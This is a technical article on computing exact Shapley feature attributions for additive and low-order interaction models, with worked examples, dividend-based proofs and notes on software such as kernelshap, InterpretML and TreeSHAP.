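# Exact Shapley attributions for additive and low-order interaction models

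## Shapley attributions, interaction order and the meaning of exact

A Shapley attribution is one input feature's share of a single prediction by a machine-learning model. The features' shares add up to the difference between that prediction and a reference output, such as the model's average prediction. Lloyd Shapley introduced the underlying rule in game theory in 1953, as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. It became popular in machine learning after Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published their SHAP method in 2017. A typical use is in lending, where banks have to give reasons when they decline a credit application. Hu and Wang (2023), in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, recommend attributions measured against a reference point as a way to find those reasons.

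Shapley's rule is hard to compute because it generally requires the model's output for every subset of the features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. Almost all of this computation is redundant for an additive model (a constant plus one function of each feature), and much of it is redundant for models whose terms combine only two or three features at a time. The short formulas for such models all follow from one identity, which describes how Shapley's rule splits a joint effect among the features that produce it.

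### The game, the formula and the axioms

The set $N = \{1, \dots, p\}$ indexes the features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features whose actual values are used while the others are treated as absent. A game, or value function, $v$ assigns each coalition a number $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. So $v(N)$ is the prediction, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the output when no features are known.

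Adding feature $i$ to a coalition changes the value by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. This number usually depends on which features are already present. Shapley's rule deals with that by averaging: line the features up in every possible order, add them one at a time, record what $i$ contributes when its turn comes, and take the mean over all $p!$ orders. Many orders put the same set $S$ in front of $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before it and $(p-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, so grouping the orders by $S$ gives the usual form of the formula:

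$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Shapley's own starting point was a set of axioms. In *A value for n-person games* (reprinted 2009) he deduced the rule from three of them, and Enouen and Liu (2026), in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, explain that later authors split one of the three in two. The modern list, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, state as conditions on the game, has four entries:

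- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: if features $j$ and $k$ make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither, then $\phi_j=\phi_k$.
- Dummy: if feature $j$ never changes the value of any coalition, then $\phi_j=0$.
- Linearity: the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each game, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its attributions by that constant.

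Exactly one rule satisfies all four, and it is the formula above.

All $p$ attributions use the same $2^p$ coalition values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit for this calculation at about 20 features, which means 1,048,576 coalitions. If each coalition value is an average over 100 rows of data, explaining one prediction with 20 features takes roughly 105 million model calls.

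### Three ways to treat a feature as absent

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a game needs a rule for filling the gap. Write $x$ for the input to explain, $z$ for a fixed reference point and $X$ for a random input from the data. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, list the three common choices side by side:

| Game | Value of coalition $S$ | Absent features |
|---|---|---|
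| Baseline | $v(S)=f(x_S,\,z_{N\setminus S})$ | take the reference values |
| Marginal | $v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})]$ | vary as in the background data, whatever the known values are |
| Conditional | $v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | vary as they do among inputs that share the known values |

Many authors call the marginal game "interventional" and the conditional game "observational". Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the marginal game as a baseline game with a randomly drawn reference point. Because Shapley values are linear in the game, each marginal attribution is the average of the baseline attributions over those draws.

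The conditional game requires the distribution of the absent features given the known ones. This distribution is typically unknown, so *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the whole calculation as an estimation problem. That paper also calls the conditional version standard in the field. Mayer and Wüthrich, however, observe that the common sampling algorithms typically use the marginal game because it takes less computation. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "SHAP" alone which game a paper or package uses. All three games have $v(N)=f(x)$, but their values can differ on every other coalition, most of all when features are correlated.

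### A model with three features

A small model is enough to show the whole calculation:

$$f(x)=10+2x_1+x_2^2-3x_3+x_1x_2.$$

The input to explain is $(3,2,1)$, and the game is the baseline game with reference point $(1,0,0)$, so each coalition value is the output of one model call. For $\{1,2\}$, features 1 and 2 take their actual values and feature 3 takes its reference value, so the coalition value is $f(3,2,0)=10+6+4-0+6=26$.

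| Coalition | Model input | Value |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (1, 0, 0) | 12 |
| {1} | (3, 0, 0) | 16 |
| {2} | (1, 2, 0) | 18 |
| {3} | (1, 0, 1) | 9 |
| {1, 2} | (3, 2, 0) | 26 |
| {1, 3} | (3, 0, 1) | 13 |
| {2, 3} | (1, 2, 1) | 15 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (3, 2, 1) | 23 |

With three features, the formula's weights are 1/3 for a contribution to the empty coalition, 1/6 for a contribution to each single feature and 1/3 for a contribution to the remaining pair. Hence

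$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(16-12)+\tfrac16(26-18)+\tfrac16(13-9)+\tfrac13(23-15)=6,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac13(18-12)+\tfrac16(26-16)+\tfrac16(15-9)+\tfrac13(23-13)=8,$$

$$\phi_3=\tfrac13(9-12)+\tfrac16(13-16)+\tfrac16(15-18)+\tfrac13(23-26)=-3.$$

The sum is 11, which is the prediction of 23 minus the reference output of 12, as efficiency requires.

The individual differences are more informative than the totals. Feature 3 contributes −3 to every coalition, so a single difference would have been enough to find its average. Feature 1 contributes 4 when feature 2 is absent and 8 when feature 2 is present, regardless of feature 3. Feature 2 comes before feature 1 in exactly half of all orders, so feature 1's average is 6. The table required eight model calls, and much of their output was redundant.

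### Dividends and equal sharing

Dividends make that repetition visible. The dividend of a coalition is the part of its value that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. The empty coalition has dividend $\theta_\emptyset=v(\emptyset)$, and every larger coalition $B$ has whatever remains after subtracting the dividends of its proper subsets:

$$\theta_B=v(B)-\sum_{A\subsetneq B}\theta_A .$$

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, give this recursion together with the equivalent explicit form, which goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi:

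$$\theta_B=\sum_{A\subseteq B}(-1)^{|B|-|A|}\,v(A).$$

By construction, the value of any coalition is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, $v(S)=\sum_{B\subseteq S}\theta_B$. The dividends are the only numbers with this property, because the recursion determines each one in turn.

In the example, the single features have dividends $16-12=4$, $18-12=6$ and $9-12=-3$. The pair $\{1,2\}$ has dividend $26-16-18+12=4$. The same calculation for $\{1,3\}$ gives $13-16-9+12=0$, and the dividends of $\{2,3\}$ and the full set are also zero. The four nonzero dividends and the constant 12 therefore reproduce all eight coalition values.

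Shapley's axioms turn the dividends directly into attributions. For each non-empty set $B$, let $u_B$ be the simple game that has value 1 for every coalition containing all of $B$ and value 0 for every other coalition. The sum $v(S)=\sum_{B\subseteq S}\theta_B$ says that $v$ is a constant plus the games $u_B$, each multiplied by its dividend. The axioms then apply in turn:

1. In the game $u_B$, a feature outside $B$ never changes any value, so the dummy axiom gives it 0.
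2. Take two features in $B$ and a coalition that contains neither. Adding just one of them still leaves $B$ incomplete, so both contribute 0. Symmetry makes their attributions equal.
3. The attributions in $u_B$ add up to $1-0=1$ by efficiency. Each of the $|B|$ members therefore gets $1/|B|$.
4. Every feature is a dummy in the constant game. Linearity adds up the rest.

The result is the equal-sharing formula:

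$$\phi_i=\sum_{B\ni i}\frac{\theta_B}{|B|}.$$

A feature's attribution is the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain it, with each dividend divided by the size of its set. Only one rule can satisfy the axioms, because they determine the attribution at every step of the argument.

Treating the features as arriving in random order gives the same result. The dividend $\theta_B$ enters the running total when the last member of $B$ arrives. Each member is last in a fraction $1/|B|$ of the orders, so its average share is $\theta_B/|B|$. In the example, $\phi_1=4+\tfrac42=6$, $\phi_2=6+\tfrac42=8$ and $\phi_3=-3$, as in the enumeration.

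### Interaction order

The interaction order of a game is the size of the largest set with a non-zero dividend. The example has order 2. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) applies the same algebra to the value of stored memories and calls a game "$d$-additive" if every set larger than $d$ has zero dividend.

Low order makes short formulas possible. A game on 20 features has 1,048,576 coalition values, but if its order is at most 2, one constant, 20 single-feature dividends and 190 pair dividends determine all of them. The choice of Shapley's rule also matters less at low order. The Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contributions over all subsets with equal weight, multiplies the dividend of a set $B$ by $2^{1-|B|}$. That factor is 1 for a single feature and 1/2 for a pair, the same as Shapley's equal shares. The two rules first differ at triples,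 where Banzhaf uses 1/4 and Shapley 1/3.

Models have an interaction order too. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define a model of order $n$ as one that can take the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{|B|\le n} f_B(x_B),$$

a sum of component functions $f_B$, each of which depends on at most $n$ features. An additive model has order 1.

In a baseline or marginal game, the order of the game is at most the order of the model. If a model term depends only on the features in $B$, every other feature is a dummy for that term, so the term adds no dividend to any set that contains a feature outside $B$. Hu and Wang explicitly assume this property for their fast formulas and point out that the conditional game lacks it. A game can also have a lower order than its model. In the example, the pair dividend is $(x_1-1)(x_2-0)$, the product of the two features'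 differences from the reference point. It is zero for any input with $x_1=1$, and the game for that input has order 1 although the model still contains $x_1x_2$.

### Three meanings of "exact"

Authors can mean different things when they call an attribution exact, and an attribution can be exact in one sense but not in the others.

Most often, "exact" means that the attributions equal the Shapley formula's values for a stated game. Hu and Wang use the word this way for their fast formulas, as do Mayer and Wüthrich, who fix the game in advance and leave its choice to other work. Anyone with the $2^p$ coalition values can check this kind of exactness by arithmetic. It also depends on the game. If the reference point is the origin instead of $(1,0,0)$, the example's attributions are 9, 7 and −3 instead of 6, 8 and −3, and each set is exact for its game. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that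 the axioms apply only to the step from the game to the attributions and cannot repair a poorly chosen game. Sundararajan and Najmi are more critical and regard the uniqueness theorem as meaningless as support for a particular explanation method, because different games give very different results. The theorem is sound, but it assumes a game, which someone must choose because the model does not determine it.

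"Exact" can also mean free of sampling error. Software may sample coalitions or feature orderings instead of using all of them, although some sampling schemes have no error when the interaction order is low. The coalition values may also be estimated from samples, because the marginal and conditional games are expectations, so attributions can be noisy even when the software evaluates every coalition.

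Bordt and von Luxburg tested how much this second source matters using checkerboard functions, which alternate between 0 and 1 across the cells of a grid. In the marginal game with uniformly distributed data, such a function has only one dividend, which belongs to a set of $k$ features. They estimated the coalition values from between 100 and 1,000,000 samples. Too few samples produced spurious lower-order effects, which disappeared for $k=3$ as the sample grew. For $k=7$ the interaction was detectable, but a precise estimate needed prohibitively many samples. In the marginal game, one can avoid this problem by treating a fixed set of background rows as the whole distribution. Each coalition value is then an exact finite average, but the attributions are specific to those rows.

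The most ambitious meaning is faithful recovery of the model's component functions, so that a reader could get from the attributions back to the terms of the model. Here even the target needs care, because the same function has many decompositions. The example model is also equal to

$$12+2(x_1-1)+(x_2^2+x_2)-3x_3+(x_1-1)\,x_2,$$

and at $(3,2,1)$ the terms after the constant are 4, 6, −3 and 4, which are the dividends from before. The dividend of feature 2 is 6 while the original term $x_2^2$ equals 4. The missing 2 comes from the product $x_1x_2$, which does not vanish when feature 1 sits at its reference value of 1. Move the reference point to the origin and the dividends become 6, 4, −3 and 6, exactly the terms of the model as first written. Bordt and von Luxburg prove the general version: under a mild condition that both the marginal and the conditional game meet, every game corresponds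 to one decomposition of the model and every decomposition to one game.

Shapley attributions can hide a model's decomposition even when that decomposition is settled, because each joint term is split equally among its features and added to their totals. The additive model $12+3(x_1-1)+4x_2-3x_3$ also predicts 23 at $(3,2,1)$ and 12 at $(1,0,0)$, and its attributions are also 6, 8 and −3. These three numbers are therefore not enough to tell which of the two models contains an interaction.

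The conditional game can add material that is in no term of the model. Il Idrissi and colleagues work through $f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ for two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, and find

$$\phi_1=x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(x_1+x_1^2-x_2-x_2^2-1)+\tfrac{x_1x_2}{2}.$$

The two attributions add up correctly and satisfy the Shapley formula, but feature 1's share contains the square of feature 2, even though the model has no squared terms.

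Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, for models without interactions, Shapley attributions for the marginal game equal each feature's component function shifted by a constant, however strongly the features depend on one another. For the conditional game, the same theorem requires the features to be independent.

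## Additive models: each feature gets its own centred effect

Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem about models without interactions has a short proof, which also gives the formula for the attributions. The proof depends on how a model's game relates to the games of its separate terms. We write $v_f$ for the game defined by $f$ at a fixed input $x$, where $f$ can be a whole model or one of its terms.

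### Two conditions on the game

Hu and Wang require two properties of a game:

- Additivity: $v_{f+g}(S)=v_f(S)+v_g(S)$ for every coalition $S$.
- Dummy: if a term $f_B$ depends only on the features in $B$, then $v_{f_B}(S)=v_{f_B}(S\cap B)$.

Two of Shapley's axioms have similar names, but Hu and Wang's conditions apply one step earlier, where the model becomes a game.

The baseline game meets both conditions. Each coalition value is the model's output at a single input, so the value for $f+g$ is the value for $f$ plus the value for $g$. A term that depends only on the features in $B$ ignores all other coordinates, and $S\cap B$ determines which features in $B$ take their actual values, so the term has the same value for $S$ as for $S\cap B$. The marginal game also meets both conditions, because it averages baseline games over randomly drawn reference points, and averaging preserves both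 equations.

The conditional game is additive but fails the dummy condition when features are dependent. Suppose a term uses only feature 2, and features 1 and 2 are correlated. Knowing feature 1 changes the likely values of feature 2, which changes the expected value of the term even though the term does not contain feature 1.

### One difference is enough

An additive model has the form $f(x)=f_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Additivity splits its game into one game per component function. By the dummy condition, the game for $f_j$ has only two possible values, one with feature $j$ present and one with it absent:

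$$v_f(S)=f_0+\sum_{j\in S}v_{f_j}(\{j\})+\sum_{j\notin S}v_{f_j}(\emptyset).$$

When feature $i$ joins a coalition, its term moves from the second sum to the first and nothing else changes. Hence

$$v_f(S\cup\{i\})-v_f(S)=v_{f_i}(\{i\})-v_{f_i}(\emptyset).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $S$, so feature $i$ makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition. Shapley's formula is a weighted average of these contributions with weights that add up to 1, and the average of identical numbers is that number. Filling in the two games gives

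$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-f_i(z_i)\quad\text{(baseline)},\qquad \phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]\quad\text{(marginal)}.$$

Each feature gets its own effect, centred at the reference value or at the background average.

The formula works even when we can only call the model and cannot see its component functions. Adding feature $i$ to any coalition without it changes the coalition's value by $\phi_i$, so two coalition values are enough to compute $\phi_i$. The empty coalition and the $p$ single-feature coalitions give all the attributions. For 20 features, this requires 21 coalition values instead of over a million.

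Centring also removes an ambiguity in the components. Adding 5 to $f_1$ and subtracting 5 from $f_2$ changes both functions but leaves every prediction the same. The predictions therefore determine $f_1(x_1)$ only up to an additive constant, which cancels in $f_1(x_1)-\mathbb{E}[f_1(X_1)]$.

The marginal formula holds however strongly the features are correlated. The background data enter only through the average of $f_i(X_i)$, which depends on the distribution of feature $i$ alone. Bordt and von Luxburg show the contrast with the conditional game on $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The marginal attributions are $x_1$ and $x_2$. The conditional ones are

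$$\phi_1=\left(1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\right)x_1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}x_2,\qquad \phi_2=\left(1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\right)x_2-\tfrac{\rho}{2}x_1.$$

With $\rho=0.8$ and the input $(2,0)$, the attributions to features 1 and 2 are 2 and 0 in the marginal game, and 2.8 and −0.8 in the conditional game. Feature 2 is at its mean and adds nothing to the prediction, but its conditional attribution is negative because it is correlated with feature 1.

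### The example without its product term

Removing $x_1x_2$ from the running example leaves an additive model:

$$f(x)=10+2x_1+x_2^2-3x_3.$$

The model predicts 17 at the input $(3,2,1)$ and 12 at the reference point $(1,0,0)$. For a marginal game, we use a background of two rows, $(1,0,0)$ and $(3,2,2)$. All three features increase from the first row to the second, so every pair is perfectly correlated.

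| Feature | Component at the input | Component at (1, 0, 0) | Baseline attribution | Component's mean over both rows | Marginal attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The baseline attributions add up to 5, the rise from 12 to 17. The marginal attributions add up to 4, the rise from 13 to 17, because the model predicts 12 and 14 for the two background rows and their average is 13.

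For feature 2, the marginal formula subtracts the average of $x_2^2$, which is 2. A common mistake is to subtract the square of the average of $x_2$, which is only 1 and would give feature 2 an attribution of 3. That attribution is instead correct for the baseline game whose reference point is the average row $(2,1,1)$. The two games agree on features 1 and 3 because those components are straight lines.

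### Linear regression

In a linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$, every component is a straight line, and the formulas become $\beta_i(x_i-z_i)$ and $\beta_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$. The coefficients and feature means are then enough to compute every marginal attribution, without background rows. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) cites Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2014 paper for exact calculation on linear models. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper gave the second formula for independent features, but it holds for the marginal game without that assumption.

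The formulas apply to features, and one feature may appear in several terms of a regression. The documentation for kernelshap's *additive_shap* (2025), a function in an R package for Shapley attributions, includes a regression of sepal length on a quadratic in sepal width, the logarithm of petal length and the logarithm of sepal width. The model is nonlinear but additive in its two features, and the component for sepal width is the sum of its quadratic and logarithmic terms. The function does not support terms that combine features, such as $\log(x_1/x_2)$. This term is additive, however, because it equals $\log x_1-\log x_2$, so a user could split it by hand and apply the closed form.

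Correlation between features can still matter when the model is fitted. R-bloggers' *SHAP Values of Additive Models* uses 100 rows with three features: a number $x_1$ between 0 and 1, its logarithm, and an indicator for whether it exceeds 0.7. Their pairwise correlations are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.58. In the Python version, additive, permutation and kernel algorithms give the same attributions, to within $10^{-12}$, for a linear regression with cubic polynomials in the first two features. The indicator's two attribution values differ by 1.112096, exactly its fitted coefficient, but its coefficient in the rule that generated the data was 1. That rule also contained a sine wave, which the cubic polynomials could not reproduce exactly, and the correlated features absorbed part of the misfit. The attributions are exact for the fitted model, so they include its errors.

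### Splines, boosted lookup tables and neural networks

More flexible additive models use the same formula and differ only in how they represent $f_i$. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) distinguishes three popular kinds. A smooth additive model represents each component as a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces, usually cubic. An explainable boosting machine builds each component from many small decision trees, and a neural additive model gives each feature its own neural network.

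Splines are often already centred. By default, the R package mgcv makes the values of each smooth term sum to zero over the fitting data, as mgcv's *Identifiability constraints* explains. If those data are also the background, the value of the smooth term is already the marginal attribution. A user can instead make a smooth pass through zero at a chosen point. If that point is the reference value, the smooth's values are baseline attributions.

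Explainable boosting machines make the calculation especially easy to follow. As InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes, each component acts as a lookup table from feature values to scores, and the model adds the scores to an intercept. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* fits such a model to three rows, with a country and a number as features:

| Row | Target | Country score | Number score |
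|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 7 | 450 | −42.28 | 42.28 |
| Fiji, 8 | 550 | 84.55 | 15.45 |
| Peru, 9 | 350 | −42.28 | −57.72 |

The intercept is 450. The model overfits these data completely, so each row's scores plus the intercept equal its target. Both score columns average zero over the three rows, so the scores are exactly the marginal attributions with the training data as background. The software displays these scores as its local explanation.

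The scores must be centred again if the background changes. Suppose the background is the two Peruvian rows, for which the model predicts 400 on average. The country score averages −42.28 over these rows and the number score averages −7.72. Subtracting these averages from the first row's scores gives 0 for Peru and 50 for the number 7, which add up to the difference between the row's prediction of 450 and the average of 400. Peru gets 0 because every row in the background is Peruvian, although its score in the raw table is −42.28.

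Baseline attributions need no centring because each is the difference between a term's values at the input and at the baseline, so any constant added to the term cancels. In a model from InterpretML's *Group Importances*, a term named "bp" adds about 33.1 to the prediction when the feature is 0.1 and about 36.7 when it is 0.13. For an input of 0.13 and a baseline value of 0.1, the attribution is about 3.6, regardless of how the software centred the curve.

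In a neural additive model, each feature's network can have an arbitrary offset, so its raw output is generally not an attribution. Subtracting each network's average output over the background rows removes the offset, and computing these averages takes one evaluation per row and feature. Bassan and colleagues prove that averaging a neural or tree component exactly over a large input domain can be intractable, but a finite background avoids that problem.

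### Boosted trees with only some additive features

The proof for feature $i$ never used the additivity of the rest of the model. If

$$f(x)=f_i(x_i)+g(x_{N\setminus\{i\}}),$$

feature $i$ is a dummy for $g$, however complicated $g$ is, and its attribution is still its own centred effect. This is why feature 3 contributed −3 to every coalition in the full running example.

*SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) applies this idea to gradient-boosted trees, which predict by adding the outputs of many decision trees. A tree with a single split uses only one feature, so a model made only of such trees is additive. Libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM also accept interaction constraints, which control which features may appear together in a tree. A modeller can use them to keep some features additive and let the others interact.

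Mayer compares SHAP values with partial dependence. The partial dependence of a feature at value $t$ is the model's average prediction when every row in a dataset has that feature set to $t$. Mayer proves that for an additively modelled feature, the SHAP values equal the partial dependence plus a constant. Each tree in the model falls into one of two groups:

1. Some trees never split on the feature. They give it a SHAP value of 0, and their partial dependence on it is flat.
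2. The remaining trees split only on that feature. Since no other feature can share the credit, the SHAP value is the tree's output minus a constant. The tree's partial dependence is its output.

Summing over the trees gives the result for both versions of TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for tree models. The interventional version computes the marginal game. The path-dependent version estimates absent features from the share of training rows that went down each branch, so its values can depend on how the trees are built as well as on their combined output. Mayer's argument therefore needs each tree to be additive, and single splits and interaction constraints guarantee this. For the path-dependent version, it would not be enough for interactions to cancel between trees.

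Mayer illustrates the result with 82,017 synthetic workers' compensation claims and ten features. Two XGBoost models predict the logarithm of a claim's final cost, and the plots show 1,000 rows from the training data. The first model consists of 484 rounds of single-split trees. In its SHAP plots of each row's attribution against its feature value, the points run exactly parallel to the partial dependence curves. Being female raises the predicted log cost by about 0.32 with everything else fixed, or roughly 38% on the original scale.

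The second model has 202 trees with up to two levels of splits. Interaction constraints keep only the accident date and the sex indicator additive. For these two features, the SHAP plots are still parallel to partial dependence, and rows with the same feature value receive the same attribution. The other features show vertical scatter because their effects can depend on other features, so rows with the same feature value can receive different attributions. An additive feature's SHAP plot therefore fully describes its effect in the model, while the plot for a feature with scatter mixes its own effect with its shares of joint effects.

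### From a fitted model to attributions

The calculation takes four steps for an additive model:

1. Make sure the model has no joint terms. Explainable boosting machines include them by default. According to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, the software adds three pair terms per feature for classification and five for regression unless the user sets `interactions` to 0.
2. Read each feature's component function at the input, adding up all terms that use the same feature. In R, kernelshap takes the term contributions from the model's own `predict` function. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* has a method, `eval_terms`, that returns them for each row. If the software does not expose the components, the partial dependence curve supplies each one up to a constant.
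3. Average each component over the background rows and subtract the result. For a baseline game, subtract the component's value at the reference point.
4. Check that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the same background rows, or minus the prediction at the reference point.

The sum must use the scale on which the model adds its terms. This scale is the log-odds for a logistic model and the logarithm of the cost for Mayer's claims models.

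If two correct programs disagree, a likely reason is that they use different background data. According to the kernelshap documentation, its additive shortcut should match the package's general algorithms when those algorithms use the full training data as background. A smaller sample has slightly different component means, which shifts each feature's attributions by a constant. The differences between rows stay the same, so this kind of disagreement is easy to recognise.

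The sum check can also expose an interaction that the user overlooked. The Python package SHAP has an explainer for additive models, and its documentation warns that models with higher-order effects will get incorrect answers that don't add up. In the running example with its product term, switching on each feature by itself from the reference point gives differences of 4, 6 and −3. These add up to 7, but the prediction rises by 11.

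The check works only if all the differences start from the same coalition. Switching the features on one after another gives the outputs 12, 16, 26 and 23, and the differences 4, 10 and −3. Such differences add up to the total change, here 11, for any model because the intermediate outputs cancel, yet the correct attributions are 6, 8 and −3. The check should also cover many different rows, because whenever $x_1=1$, the pair dividend is zero and even the separate differences add up to the total change.

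## Pairwise interactions: four evaluations per feature

Once the running example includes the product term $x_1x_2$ again, one difference is no longer enough to compute a feature's attribution. Feature 1 contributes 4 when feature 2 is absent and 8 when it is present, and its attribution is the average, 6. Hu and Wang prove that two differences are enough for every feature of a model whose terms combine at most two features, if the game meets their additivity and dummy conditions.

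Take any coalition $S$ without feature $i$, and let $\bar S=N\setminus(S\cup\{i\})$ be the complementary coalition, which contains all the other features that are not in $S$. Then

$$\phi_i=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\bar S\cup\{i\})-v(\bar S)\bigr].$$

Hu and Wang's proof goes through the terms of the model, but dividends give a shorter one. When feature $i$ joins $S$, the value changes by the dividends of all sets that contain $i$ and otherwise only members of $S$. If no set larger than a pair has a dividend, this leaves

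$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=\theta_i+\sum_{j\in S}\theta_{ij}.$$

The same holds for $\bar S$. Every other feature belongs to exactly one of the two coalitions, so the two contributions add up to $2\theta_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_{ij}$. Half of this is $\theta_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_{ij}$, the equal-sharing formula for a game of order 2. Any coalition $S$ gives the same result because the choice only determines which of the two contributions contains each pair dividend.

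In the running example, the empty coalition and its complement $\{2,3\}$ give feature 1 the contributions $16-12=4$ and $23-15=8$, so $\phi_1=(4+8)/2=6$. The coalition $\{2\}$ and its complement $\{3\}$ give the contributions $26-18=8$ and $13-9=4$, which also average to 6.

The proof uses only dividends of sets that contain $i$, so the formula is exact for any feature that has no interactions above pairs, even if other features interact three or four at a time.

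Choosing the empty coalition for every feature keeps the number of evaluations low, because all features then share $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(N)$. Each feature adds two more values, except the last, whose attribution follows from efficiency. The total is therefore $2p$ coalition values, or 40 for 20 features. With three features it is 6 of the 8 possible values, so the saving only becomes worthwhile in larger models.

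Sampling feature orders at random introduces an error that the exact formula avoids. For a model with the term $x_1x_2$, Hu and Wang show that the estimate of $\phi_1$ from $m$ random orders has standard error $|(x_1-z_1)(x_2-z_2)|/\sqrt{4m}$. In the running example, this is 0.4 for 25 orders and 0.2 for 100. They also timed both approaches on 10,000 inputs to a pairwise model with ten features. The exact formula took 0.034 seconds, while the sampling method in the software library Captum took 0.57 seconds with 25 samples and 2.35 seconds with 100.

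### The part of a game that Shapley's rule ignores

A more general fact lies behind the pairing of complements. Any game is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)+v(N\setminus S)\bigr].$$

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the attributions depend only on the odd part. In the even part, a coalition and its complement have the same value, so feature $i$'s contributions to $S$ and to $\bar S$ are equal and opposite. Shapley's formula weights them equally, so they cancel. The paper uses this result to explain why paired sampling, which evaluates every sampled coalition together with its complement, works well.

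The four-evaluation formula gives feature $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$ in the odd part. For a pairwise game this contribution is the same for every $S$, so the odd part is additive. In the running example, the odd part is −5.5 for the empty coalition, 0.5 for $\{1\}$, 2.5 for $\{2\}$ and 8.5 for $\{1,2\}$. Feature 1 therefore adds 6 to the odd part whether or not feature 2 is present.

Game theorists had already studied such games for another reason. Kar, Mitra and Mutuswami (2005), in *On the coincidence of the Prenucleolus and the Shapley Value*, define a class of games in which each player's contributions to a coalition and its complement add up to a constant. They prove that half this constant is the player's Shapley value, and that in these games Shapley's rule agrees with the prenucleolus, a rule that makes the most dissatisfied coalitions as satisfied as possible. Their proof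 also gives the combined attribution of any group $S$, which for a game with a non-zero starting value is

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)+v(N)-v(\emptyset)\bigr].$$

Features 1 and 2 together get $(26-9+23-12)/2=14$, which is $6+8$.

This class also contains games with higher-order interactions. An example is $f(x)=x_1x_2x_3x_4$, with every feature equal to 1 at the input and −1 at the reference point. A coalition has value 1 if its size is even and −1 if it is odd. Each coalition therefore has the same value as its complement, all four attributions are 0, and the four-evaluation formula gives 0 for every choice of $S$, although the game has order 4. Mayer and Wüthrich suggest testing for pairwise games by checking whether a regression on complementary pairs gives the same attributions for every choice of coalitions. This product passes their test, so passing does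 not prove that a game has only pairwise interactions.

### The attributions as row sums

A matrix can hold all the dividends of a pairwise game. Mayer and Wüthrich represent a coalition by a vector $z$ that has a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each feature absent. After subtracting $v(\emptyset)$, every pairwise game has the form $v(z)=z^\top Az$. The diagonal entry $a_{jj}$ is the dividend of feature $j$, because $z_j^2=z_j$, and $a_{jk}+a_{kj}$ is the dividend of the pair. Equal sharing then gives

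$$\phi_j=\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^p(a_{jk}+a_{kj}),$$

the $j$-th row sum of the symmetrised matrix $\tfrac12(A+A^\top)$. For the running example this matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&6&0\\0&0&-3\end{pmatrix},$$

with row sums 6, 8 and −3. The pair dividend of 4 appears as two entries of 2, one in each feature's row.

Filling in the matrix for 20 features takes 211 coalition values, compared with 40 for the attributions alone. The extra values are needed to compute the individual pair dividends, which show which features interact with each other.

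### Dividing a product term

When the model's terms are available, each pair term can be handled by itself. For a baseline game, the four-evaluation formula applied to a term $f_{12}$ gives feature 1 the share

$$\tfrac12\bigl[f_{12}(x_1,z_2)-f_{12}(z_1,z_2)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f_{12}(x_1,x_2)-f_{12}(z_1,x_2)\bigr].$$

For the product $\beta x_1x_2$ this simplifies to $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(x_1-z_1)(x_2+z_2)$: the change in feature 1, multiplied by the average of feature 2's two values.

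A common error is to split the change in a reported interaction term equally between its two features. In the running example, $x_1x_2$ rises from 0 at the reference point to 6 at the input. The correct shares are $\tfrac12(3-1)(2+0)=2$ for feature 1 and $\tfrac12(2-0)(3+1)=4$ for feature 2. An equal split would assign 3 to each, giving attributions of 7, 7 and −3 instead of 6, 8 and −3. Both sets add up to 11, so the sum check from the additive case cannot detect the mistake.

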